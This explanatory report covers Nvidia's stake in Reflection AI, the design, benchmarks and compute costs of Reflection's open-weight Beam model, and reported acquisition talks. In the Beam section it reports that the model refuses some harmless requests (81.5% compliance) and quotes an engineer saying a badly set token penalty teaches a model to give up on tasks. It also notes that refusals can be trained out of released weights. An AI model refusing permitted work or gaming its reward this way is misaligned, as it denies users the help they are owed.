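# Nvidia, Reflection AI and the ownership of open-weight AI developers

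## What is an open-weight model, and how does Nvidia earn its money?

Nvidia is a US company that designs most of the processors on which developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It also builds models and invests in other companies that build them. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*. Five weeks later, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection AI, a US startup, or to add to the $800 million it had already invested there (recounted in Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*). Both businesses focus on open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Nvidia's potential gain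 from owning these businesses depends on how such models work and how Nvidia earns its money.

### Weights, training and inference

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text, including computer code. Each is built around a very long list of numbers called weights. The program turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

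Developers set a model's weights through training. Their computers run the model over a very large body of text, compare its prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. Later rounds of training adjust the weights in a similar way, using graded answers and tasks. The result is a set of files, often hundreds of gigabytes for a large model. The computer time needed to produce those files can be very expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing.

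Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. The developer pays for training before the first user arrives, whereas inference costs money with every question. Both consist of the same simple arithmetic, which a machine can do in parallel, so graphics processing units (GPUs) suit them well. Nvidia first built GPUs for gaming, as Our World in Data (2026) explains, and AI developers adopted them later. Developers call the processing capacity they need "compute", whether they buy it as chips or rent it by the hour. A free model therefore still costs money to use, and much of that money goes to whoever supplies the compute.

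### Closed, open-weight and fully open-source models

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Its weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, and everyone else uses it through an app or a paid interface. Anthropic sets the price and can change the model or cut off a customer.

Reflection's Beam is an open-weight model. The company released it on 5 October 2026, according to TMTPost's *英伟达据悉洽谈追加投资或收购AI初创公司Reflection AI*, a Chinese news item on the talks with Nvidia. Anyone who downloads the weights of such a model can run it on their own machines and train it further on their own data, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copy. The terms of use vary a good deal by licence. Some licences permit nearly everything, but Meta's licence for its Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission first.

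A fully open-source model, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, comes with its training data and complete training code as well as its weights. Outsiders can study the data and code and, if they can afford the compute, repeat the training. With weights alone, they can use and alter a model but cannot find out what data it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch.

Journalists and companies often ignore this distinction. Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) describes Reflection as an "open-source startup", and Nvidia refers to "open-source foundation models" in its filings. In business news, "open-source" usually covers open-weight models too.

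### How the developer of a free model gets paid

The most obvious source of income for an open-weight developer is hosting. Many customers do not want to run a large model themselves, so the developer runs it for them and charges by the amount of text it processes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek sells this service and also publishes its weights. But any cloud company can download the same weights and sell the same service without having paid for the training, and competition then pushes the price towards the cost of the compute. The developer keeps some advantages, such as knowing the model best and having the next version first.

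Selling support for free software is an older idea. Red Hat built a large business on Linux, a free operating system, by selling companies maintenance and help when things broke. A model developer can do the same, and can also charge for customisation, which means training the model further on a client's documents or code so that it handles that client's work better.

Developers can also sell installations on the customer's own premises. A bank, a hospital or a defence ministry may be unable to send its data to an outside server, or unwilling to rely on a service that a foreign company could switch off. Open weights allow the developer to set up the model in the customer's own data centre, without an internet connection if necessary. The French developer Mistral sells such installations. It has also kept some of its stronger models closed while giving others away, which is another way to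 earn money.

All of this income comes after the developer has paid for training, and much of it depends on selling people's time or reselling compute. Until it grows large enough, investors have to cover the gap. A chip supplier is an unusual investor because it can profit from a free model even if the developer never does. Running the model takes processors, which somebody has to buy or rent. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) told shareholders that demand for open-source models "promotes use of our products worldwide". It also warned that the same models could reduce demand for its products if people ran them mainly on competitors' hardware.

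### Nvidia's revenue and profit

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, so the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027 ended on 25 October 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter, 103% more than a year before, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of revenue according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Gaming, Nvidia's original business, is now part of the small remainder, which the company calls edge computing.

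| Billions of US dollars | Quarter to July 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 46.7 | 96.2 | 115.8 |
| Net income | 26.4 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Data centre revenue | 41.1 | 89.0 | 107.6 |
| of which hyperscale customers | 24.2 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| of which all other data centre customers | 16.9 | 40.3 | 47.5 |
| Edge computing revenue | 5.6 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

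The October split by customer type comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarizes Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The July figures come from Nvidia's quarterly report.

Nvidia can afford its deals because its margins are high. In the October quarter, it kept about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of its products. Its operating expenses, including research, were only $9.2 billion. At that quarter's rate of profit, the price of Hugging Face equals about 18 days of net income.

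Nvidia now also profits from its shares in other companies. In the six months to July 2026, it recorded gains of $23.7 billion on these shares, up from $2.1 billion in the same months of 2025. The 2026 gains made up about a sixth of its profit before tax. Part of Nvidia's reported profit therefore depends on the value of the companies it invests in, some of which are its customers.

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, which is a week longer than usual. According to secwatch.observer, its advance commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion within three months, so a drop in customer orders would leave it with a lot of hardware to sell elsewhere.

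The November results were the first since Nvidia's leadership changed. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, reported that Huang, a co-founder, had stepped down as chief executive, president and board member. Kress, the finance chief, is running the company while the board looks for a successor.

### How few customers does Nvidia depend on?

In the July quarter, a single direct customer accounted for 16% of Nvidia's revenue. A year earlier, two direct customers had made up 39% of the quarter's revenue, so on this measure Nvidia now depends less on its very largest buyers. Over the half-year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, or 44% in total. Nvidia does not name these customers.

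The direct-customer percentages do not always show who ends up with Nvidia's hardware, because direct customers include distributors and server manufacturers as well as cloud companies and model developers. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, where several big server makers are based, accounted for $27 billion of the July quarter's revenue. Many of the servers these customers assemble presumably end up with US technology companies.

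Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Axios that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue ultimately comes from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. This is one investor's estimate, with no published calculation behind it.

Estrada (2026) reported in August that Kress, Nvidia's CFO, said about half of the company's data centre business comes from customers other than hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Nvidia's accounts roughly support that claim, as these other customers supplied 45% of data centre revenue in the July quarter and 44% in the October quarter.

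The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Hyperscale sales made up about 52% of Nvidia's total revenue in the October quarter, about 18 percentage points below Ellerbroek's 70%. Smaller cloud companies could account for much of the difference. CoreWeave, for instance, buys Nvidia's systems and rents them to OpenAI, among others. If Nvidia counts such a sale outside the hyperscale group while Ellerbroek attributes it to OpenAI, both claims can be right. The 70% remains unproven, but a figure well above half is plausible. Even if Nvidia sells to many buyers, those buyers can depend on a few companies' spending to stay in business.

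Several of the seven are also developing custom chips, which are AI processors designed for their own use, in part so they can buy fewer GPUs from Nvidia. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have such projects, according to Axios' *Nvidia almighty*.

### From selling chips to owning the developer

Nvidia can have several kinds of arrangement with a model developer, which differ in how much influence it gets and how much risk it takes on. The loosest is a supply contract, in which the developer, or the cloud company it rents from, buys chips and Nvidia has no say in what anyone builds with them. Nvidia sometimes provides financial guarantees as well. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments, up to a total of $105 billion, for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI is to rent.

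With a minority stake, Nvidia buys too few shares in the developer to control it. Nvidia gains if the shares rise, and it may negotiate a board seat or regular information about the company's plans. The developer gets cash and may spend much of it on Nvidia's products. Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia is in effect paying for some of its own sales. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares and only $0.3 billion on acquiring whole companies. By the end of July, it held $99 billion in equity investments and had promised a further $25 billion. These sums cover many kinds of companies, not just model developers.

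An acqui-hire goes further, though the startup remains a separate legal entity. The larger company hires the people it wants and pays for a licence to the technology, while the startup keeps its name, its remaining staff and any business it can still carry on. Nvidia made a deal of this type in December 2025 with the chip startup Groq, whose founder, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia. Acqui-hires are attractive partly because they can be quick. Constantin wrote, citing the Financial Times, that one could give Nvidia access to Reflection's staff and technology without a lengthy review by the authorities.

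In a full acquisition, Nvidia would take over the whole developer, including its contracts, debts and any lawsuits, and could decide what the developer releases and under what licence. Large acquisitions generally need clearance from competition authorities before they can close. Under the usual open licences, people who have already downloaded a model may keep using it even after the developer is sold, so the buyer is paying mainly for the team and its unreleased models.

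### Main events, 2025 and 2026

- 22 September 2025: Nvidia and OpenAI announce a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.
- 9 October 2025: Reflection announces a $2 billion funding round, with Nvidia among the investors.
- 18 November 2025: Nvidia commits up to $10 billion to Anthropic.
- 24 December 2025: Groq announces that Nvidia will license its technology and hire its founder.
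- August 2026: Nvidia agrees to guarantee payments on OpenAI's planned data centres in Ohio.
- 3 September 2026: Nvidia announces the purchase of Hugging Face.
- 5 October 2026: Reflection releases Beam, its first open-weight model.
- 10 October 2026: The Financial Times reports early talks between Nvidia and Reflection.
- 12 November 2026: Nvidia's board announces Huang's resignation and names Kress interim chief executive.
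- 17 November 2026: Nvidia reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

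## What is Reflection AI, and how good is its model?

Reflection AI is a New York company of about 230 people that develops open-weight models and hopes to make money from the software and services around them. Misha Laskin, now its chief executive, and Ioannis Antonoglou, its president and chief technology officer, founded it in March 2024 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Both came from Google DeepMind. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and its successors AlphaZero and MuZero, according to *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile by the investor Sequoia Capital. Those programs improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reflection later relied heavily on the same method to train Beam, its first open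 model.

### From coding agents to open weights

The founders spent their first year working in secret on coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks with little supervision. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that their agent Asimov ran on other developers' models. Reflection therefore had no large model of its own to give away.

That changed in October 2025, when the company raised $2 billion and presented itself as an American answer to DeepSeek. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, it planned to publish its models' weights but keep its datasets and full training pipelines private, so that it could sell complete systems to businesses and governments. Laskin also promised to be clear with customers about where the training data came from. On its website, Reflection AI now offers software for customising and running agents, the physical infrastructure that software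 runs on (which it calls an "AI factory") and finished applications on top.

The model took longer than planned. Reflection first aimed to release it in early 2026, but from February its managers said only "later this year". In August, FutureSearch's median forecast for the release was 25 January 2027, so the October launch came earlier than FutureSearch expected. Also in August, the White House exempted US open-weight models from security reviews before release, which removed one possible cause of delay.

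### Three rounds of funding

Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion, according to FutureSearch. The company came out of secrecy in March 2025 with $130 million from the venture capital firms Sequoia, CRV and Lightspeed, at a valuation of about $545 million. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. In March 2026 it reportedly raised about $2.5 billion more, at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money. Its valuation rose about 46-fold over that year, and it released no model of its own during that time.

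The 2026 round probably closed, although the evidence is thin. FutureSearch treats the money as raised, and Laskin told CNBC in April that the company was valued at $25 billion. But the round got so little coverage that Wikipedia still listed the 2025 round as the latest when FutureSearch checked. The only participant FutureSearch names is JPMorgan's Security and Resiliency Initiative, which it describes as "reported".

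Accounts also differ on who led the 2025 round. Particle News names Nvidia as the leader, while FutureSearch only lists it among the backers. The Wall Street Journal called Nvidia the round's "financial anchor". An anchor commits a large sum early so that others follow, whereas the lead investor usually negotiates the terms. Nvidia invested about $800 million, roughly 40% of the money, so it was probably the largest investor even if it didn't lead. The others included Sequoia, Lightspeed, the Singaporean state fund GIC, the bank Citi and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

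Nobody has published the size of Nvidia's stake, but it can be estimated from Reflection's valuations. GMI Cloud, one of Reflection's compute suppliers, wrote that Reflection was worth $8 billion after the 2025 round. If that figure includes the money raised in that round, Nvidia's $800 million bought about 10%. Those shares would have been worth $2.5 billion at the 2026 valuation, and the new shares issued in the 2026 round would have reduced Nvidia's stake to about 9%. In October, the Financial Times still gave Nvidia's total investment as $800 million, which suggests that Nvidia put little or nothing into the 2026 round.

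### How Nvidia came to invest $800 million

The fullest account of the investment is a Wall Street Journal article from March 2026, *How Nvidia CEO's Night at the Opera Showcases Role as AI Kingmaker*, which Parekh's newsletter post *AI* quotes at length. Laskin was looking for a large backer in 2025, and Sequoia arranged a meeting with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Laskin already knew that Huang wanted to support American open models and ensure they ran on Nvidia's chips.

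Reflection was trying to raise $1 billion. Huang committed Nvidia to half of that and then encouraged venture capital firms to join, and the round grew to $2 billion. Nvidia's engineers also worked with Reflection on a very large GPU cluster for training, and Nvidia introduced Laskin to potential customers, including big US companies and foreign governments that want AI systems under their own control. Laskin told investors privately that the two companies might share revenue if they sold their technology as one package, but the passages that Parekh quotes mention no signed agreement.

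Nvidia's stake of around 10% would not normally let it decide what Reflection builds. One large investor in Reflection described the company to the Journal as a "business arm" of Nvidia, and a Reflection executive told a possible recruit in London, "When you are talking to us, you are talking to Nvidia." Neither remark is good evidence of control, because the investor is unnamed and somebody trying to hire an engineer has good reason to play up a famous partner. The Journal also reported that Nvidia does not explicitly require the companies it invests in to spend the money on its products, although some depend on Nvidia so much that they have in effect ruled out other chips.

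Reflection is better described as dependent on Nvidia than as controlled by it. It trained its first model on Nvidia's processors, with help from Nvidia's engineers, and found some of its potential customers through Nvidia. Much of this support seems to have depended on Huang's personal interest, and he left Nvidia in November.

### How Reflection built Beam

Reflection presented Beam on 5 October 2026, but only a selected group could try it then, through a waitlist, according to *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). Reflection released the weights on 16 October. Some news items, including TMTPost's, give the date of the preview, 5 October, as the release date. The public could not yet download the model when the Financial Times reported the talks with Nvidia on 10 October.

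Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token (a word or word fragment). Most of its 52 layers contain 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component picks eight of them for each token. As a result, the model uses about 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion weights per token. The amount of computation depends mainly on the smaller number, but the machine has to hold all the weights in memory. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 250 gigabytes. Reflection's engineers tested this compressed version on four of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which is far too much hardware for a home user but modest for a company.

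The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam's training. In the first phase, the model learned to predict the next token in 23.8 trillion tokens of text. About 35% was computer code and another 24% covered science, technology and mathematics, so well over half the text was relevant to the technical work Beam is meant for. This phase took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. In a middle phase, the model learned to work with much longer documents, up to about a million tokens at once.

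The next phase, reinforcement learning, used more hardware. Reflection ran roughly 10,500 GB300 GPUs for about four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks such as fixing bugs, operating a command line or solving mathematical problems. For every GPU that updated the model's weights, between four and five generated attempts. This phase took about 7 million GPU-hours, roughly twice the 3.2 million used in the first. The engineers believe it was one of the largest such runs by any open-weight developer, and they saw no sign that more training had stopped improving the model.

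Reflection also trained a separate version of the model on safety and then merged what the two versions had learned. On the company's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection rates the model's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam makes no material difference compared with similar models that people can already download. Refusals offer limited protection because anyone with the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing.

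The release of 16 October included several compressed versions of Beam, code for further training and tools for checking how such training changes the model (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). It also included a small "drafter" model that guesses several tokens ahead so that Beam only has to check them. In Reflection's tests, Beam produced text about two to three times as fast with the drafter. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification with few conditions. The licence for Muse Spark Open, which Meta had released the day before, is stricter. Products built on Meta's model must display its name, and companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement before they can sell access to it.

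### Does Beam need fewer tokens per task?

Reflection promotes Beam mainly as a model that finishes a task with less text, and therefore less compute, rather than as the most capable open-weight model. Models like Beam write out their reasoning before they answer, and a customer who rents the model pays for every token of that reasoning. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A model that charges $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 tokens to fix a bug costs 3 cents per fix, while a model at twice the price that needs only 10,000 tokens costs 2 cents.

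To get this behaviour, Reflection's engineers changed the scoring during reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward for a correct solution but lost some of it for unnecessary tokens beyond a set budget. The budget rises with the model's effort level, which users can choose. Antonoglou told Marshall that a careless version of this penalty backfires, because giving up is the easiest way to save tokens and the model "will just learn to not solve the task". He said the model learns to be both correct and brief only with a very large amount of practice.

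Reflection claims that Beam matches GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on advanced reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the compute. Constantin notes that Reflection calls this an approximate comparison, not a measured cost. Reflection estimates compute per token from the number of active weights. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion and Beam has 23.4 billion, so by that estimate GLM-5.2 uses about 1.7 times as much compute per token. To account for the rest of the claimed difference, GLM-5.2 would have to generate about twice as many tokens per task as Beam.

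Independent support is preliminary. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, to which Reflection gave early access, posted on 5 October that early signs suggested Beam would rank among the open models that use the fewest tokens for their level of ability. This compares Beam only with models about as capable as it is. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026) reproduces the post.

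Cost per task was still impossible to check at release. Reflection had set no price for its hosted service, which was free during a public beta. Meta's model cost $4.25 per million output tokens, but Meta had not published how many tokens the model uses per task. The most awkward omission is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Reflection left out of its chart of scores against tokens even though Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares well with it. DeepSeek's model has only 16 billion active weights when generating text. By Reflection's own method of estimating, Beam would save compute only if DeepSeek's model used about one and a half times as many tokens as Beam for the same task.

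### Beam's scores, and how it ranks

The following scores come from Reflection's technical report. Terminal-Bench tests command-line use, and DeepSWE tests software engineering. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many academic subjects, and CritPt tests research-level physics.

| Model (developer, country) | Total / active weights, billions | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | CritPt |
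|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (Reflection, US) | 501 / 23 | 80.1 | 43.3 | 36.0 | 16.3 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab, US) | 975 / 41 | 63.8 | – | 29.7 | 5.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, US) | 550 / 55 | 56.4 | – | 26.7 | 3.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 744 / 40 | 81.0 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 744 / 40 | 88.2 | 61.0 | 42.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba, China) | 2,400 / 95 | 86.6 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 20.0 |
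| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 2,800 / 104 | 88.3 | 68.0 | 46.9 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek, China) | 748 / 16 | 90.6 | 74.2 | 39.1 | 14.3 |

Beam clearly outperforms the two other American models in the table, with far fewer active weights than either. Inkling narrowly beats it on a few other tests, such as finding obscure facts on the web. The table leaves out Muse Spark Open, which Meta says was the most capable US open-weight model when it was released in October. Reflection's claim to have advanced the "Western open-weight frontier" is therefore strongest when Beam is compared with the models available at the time of its preview.

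"Competitive with GLM-5.2" is a fair description of Beam for coding and work with software tools, where each model wins some tests. It is a little generous for mathematics and science. GLM-5.2 leads on all four tests in those subjects for which the technical report gives both models' scores, though on two of them by less than two points. Z.ai had also replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August, before Beam came out. Reflection's engineers concede that Kimi K3 "remain[s] ahead on raw capability", but that gap is easy to excuse because Kimi has more than four times as many active weights. The gap with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is harder to excuse, because that model needs less computation per token than Beam and scores about 31 points higher on DeepSWE. Beam beats DeepSeek's model on only a few tests, including CritPt.

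All of these scores also favour Reflection slightly because the engineers ran Beam at an effort setting of 512, the highest in their chart of token use, which allows the model to write the most. A customer who lowers the setting to save money should expect lower scores.

FutureSearch reports that Beam scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. That put Beam tenth among open-weight models, 16 points behind the leader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from China's Xiaomi. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index on 27 October. The new version gives equal weight to office-type work, coding, science and general knowledge, and 60% of it comes from tests with private questions or answers. Developers find it harder to prepare a model for these tests than for public ones, so it is not surprising if a model ranks lower on the index than in its developer's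 own tables.

On the revised index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published in November, scored 46. FutureSearch does not state which version of the index its score of 30 for Beam comes from, and it names a different leader, so that score may not be comparable with Kimi's. The 16-point gap between Beam and MiMo is more reliable because FutureSearch gives both scores in one ranking. Either way, Beam is a respectable first model but well below the best Chinese ones. FutureSearch estimates an 11% chance that any Reflection model will lead the open-weight ranking, even briefly, before 2028. Citing the technology news site The Information, it also mentions a plan for a larger version in early 2027, which may be stronger.

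### Can Reflection afford its compute?

Reflection's largest known cost is a contract with SpaceX, which owns the Colossus 2 data centre. After a start-up period, Reflection pays $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029 for access to GB300 chips there, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The 42 payments total $6.3 billion, the figure CNBC reported. In July, Reflection signed another contract, worth more than $1 billion through 2029, with the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius. Nebius confirmed the deal to reporters, according to The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026).

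Together the contracts come to about $7.3 billion, some $2.7 billion more than Reflection has ever raised. Spread evenly, they cost about $174 million a month. Even if Reflection had still had all $4.6 billion on 1 July 2026, the money would have covered the contracts only until about the end of August 2028. It had already spent some of that money, and it also pays its staff and rents large numbers of ordinary processors from Google and Amazon for the simulated computers used to train Beam.

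Either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, according to FutureSearch, so Reflection is bound to pay roughly $450 million at any given time rather than the full $6.3 billion. Reflection could therefore cut its costs quickly if it ran short of money. But SpaceX could also end the contract, for example if another customer offered more for the chips, and Reflection would then have three months to replace them or stop training at that scale.

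Some of this spending goes to Nvidia, as the Journal pointed out, because SpaceX and Nebius buy the GB300 chips that they rent out. Nvidia's $800 million equals a little over five months of the SpaceX rent, but only part of that rent pays for chips. The rest covers electricity, buildings and SpaceX's profit.

Reflection has published little about its revenue. FutureSearch's median forecast is annualized revenue of $60 million by the end of 2027, with a range from $5 million to $380 million. A year's revenue at the median would cover about 12 days of Reflection's payments to SpaceX, and at the top of the range, two and a half months. Reflection will therefore depend on new investors or a buyer for the next year or two, almost regardless of its sales. The October talks with Nvidia concerned both possibilities.

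### Agreements with governments and a Korean partner

Reflection has several agreements that could bring in larger sums. In May 2026 it joined the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission programme under an agreement that covers 17 national laboratories. In the same month it agreed to supply the US Department of War with models for classified networks, as did several other leading AI developers. It also has a sales arrangement with the computer manufacturer Dell. In South Korea, Reflection and the retail group Shinsegae plan a 250-megawatt data centre, which they present as national AI infrastructure.

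FutureSearch describes all four as memoranda without a price. Such documents usually record what the parties intend to do and do not oblige anyone to buy. Forlini describes the arrangement with the two US departments more firmly, as a partnership "to supply" Reflection's models, but also gives no amount. The contracts known to involve fixed sums are therefore the ones under which Reflection pays SpaceX and Nebius. FutureSearch thinks a government order could add $100 million "overnight", but that would cover less than three weeks of Reflection's compute bills.

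## What was reported about the talks between Nvidia and Reflection?

In October 2026, unnamed people told the Financial Times and Bloomberg that Nvidia and Reflection were in early talks about a closer relationship. Only the Financial Times reported that Nvidia might buy Reflection. No deal had become public by early December.

### Two reports with different sources

The Financial Times published its story on Saturday 10 October, five days after Reflection presented Beam. Its four reporters cited people with direct knowledge of the matter, who described early talks about Nvidia investing more in Reflection or acquiring it. The newspaper reported that the two companies could reach an agreement in the coming weeks, but that the talks could also fail. According to Constantin, it also reported that the Trump administration hopes Reflection will become a rival to cheap Chinese open models such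 as DeepSeek's.

Riley (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* that Nvidia could buy Reflection outright, hire its staff and license its technology, or increase its stake, possibly along with a larger supply of chips and computing power. Nvidia could also combine several of these options in one agreement.

Bloomberg's own source, one person familiar with the matter, said the companies had discussed Nvidia raising its investment or offering Reflection computing power, but had not agreed terms. In Constantin's summary, this source mentions neither a purchase nor an acqui-hire. That doesn't contradict the Financial Times, since one person may know about only part of a negotiation. Still, two newsrooms reported talks about money and chips, and only the Financial Times reported a possible purchase. Rumours of a purchase can also help a startup's shareholders,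 because new investors may pay more if they think a rich buyer is waiting, though nobody has shown that this influenced either report.

Most of the other coverage repeats these two stories and so adds no evidence. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times' account, and The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not verified it either. Some articles also do not clearly separate what the two sources reported. For example, *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026) attributes all the options, including a full acquisition, to the Financial Times and Bloomberg together.

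### What has happened since?

Neither company has publicly confirmed the talks. Reuters contacted both the day the story ran, outside business hours, and got no reply. In a fuller version the next day, it reported that Reflection had declined to comment and Nvidia had not immediately responded. Companies commonly refuse to discuss possible deals whether or not they are negotiating one, so these responses are weak evidence of whether the talks took place.

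The Financial Times thought an agreement was possible in the "coming weeks", which have now passed. There is no public report that a deal has been signed or that the talks have ended. Mark's post of 30 November, the most recent article on the subject, still relies on the October stories and describes nothing as confirmed. FutureSearch's timeline of Reflection's history mentions the talks but no deal.

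Nvidia is unlikely to have bought Reflection without announcing it. It announced its much cheaper purchase of Hugging Face on the day it agreed to the deal, and a takeover of Reflection would involve dozens of investors and about 230 employees. A small share purchase or a supply contract would be easier to keep private, at least for a while.

### What is there to own when the model is free?

Buying Reflection would not give Nvidia exclusive use of Beam. The Apache 2.0 licence gives everyone who receives the weights a permanent, irrevocable right to copy, change and sell them. A new owner could take down Reflection's download page, but other people could keep sharing their copies. Nvidia can already download Beam, train it further and build products on it without paying.

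Laskin has made this a selling point. "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," he said when Reflection presented the model, according to Constantin. He has a point about existing models, because a bank that runs Beam on its own servers can keep doing so whoever owns Reflection. But the bank has no such assurance about the next version, which matters a lot because developers replace their models every few months.

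The team is probably the most valuable thing a buyer would get. Few people have trained a model of this size from scratch, and Reflection's engineers have now done it once, including a very large run of reinforcement learning. But employees can resign after a sale, so buyers usually tie part of the payment to their staying for several years.

The team is also training a larger model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Until Reflection publishes that model's weights, an owner could release it, delay it or keep it private. An owner would have the same choice over the datasets and the full training pipeline, which Reflection has never released. With these, an owner could train a successor to Beam far more cheaply than an outsider who has only the weights.

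An owner would also control future licences. Apache 2.0 covers only what Reflection has released under it, so an owner could publish the next model under a stricter licence, such as one that requires large cloud companies to pay, or stop publishing weights altogether. It could also decide which hardware the engineers prepare each release for. Reflection already offers Beam in NVFP4, a compressed number format that Nvidia developed for its own chips. Outsiders may convert the weights for other processors, but have to do the work themselves.

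The last assets are Reflection's paid services, its customers and its brand. The services and customers are worth little so far, since the hosted service was free at launch and the agreements with governments have no published price. The brand is an asset because Apache 2.0 does not let other companies use Reflection's trademarks. A rival may sell access to Beam and say which model it is, but may not present itself as Reflection.

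### How large is Nvidia's stake?

Nvidia's existing $800 million stake in Reflection affects the cost of every option. Palazzolo reported in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* that Nvidia invested the whole sum in the $2 billion round of October 2025. Nvidia was by far the largest investor in that round but avoided the title of lead investor, so accounts differ on whether it led the round.

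The size of the stake Nvidia bought depends on whether the $8 billion valuation was "post-money", which includes the cash investors have just put in, or "pre-money", which leaves it out. If it was post-money, Nvidia's $800 million bought 10% of the company. If it was pre-money, Reflection was worth $10 billion after the round and Nvidia got 8%.

The second step is the 2026 funding round, in which new investors paid about $2.5 billion for shares. The company was valued at $25 billion before their investment and about $27.5 billion after it. Each earlier shareholder's percentage stake therefore fell to 25/27.5, or about 91%, of what it had been.

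| | $8 billion included the new money | $8 billion did not include it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Reflection after the 2025 round | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| Nvidia's stake after the 2025 round | 10% | 8% |
| Nvidia's stake after the 2026 round | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Value of that stake at $27.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Value of everyone else's shares | $25.0 billion | $25.5 billion |

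The higher figures are more likely, because GMI Cloud gave $8 billion as the value after the round. When Reflection was still planning to raise about $1 billion, the Financial Times put the expected valuation at $4.5 billion to $5.5 billion "including the new investment", according to DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes up to $5.5b valuation*. That was for an earlier version of the round, but the wording suggests that the people discussing it were using post-money figures.

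The calculation assumes that the 2026 round closed. Reflection AI's website supports this, listing Laskin's CNBC interview under a headline in which he "confirms latest funding round closed". The $2.5 billion figure comes from press reports, such as Khanna's for Reuters in March, when the round was still under discussion.

It also assumes that Nvidia bought nothing in 2026, that Reflection issued no other shares, for example to employees, and that Nvidia had no significant earlier holding. The last assumption may be wrong, because the DealStreetAsia article called Reflection "Nvidia-backed" in September 2025, a month before the large round. Shares cost far less before that round. If Nvidia had invested just $10 million at the March 2025 valuation of $545 million, those shares would add more than one percentage point to its stake today. New employee shares would reduce the stake. A range of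 7% to 10% is about as precise as the public numbers allow.

### Buying the whole company

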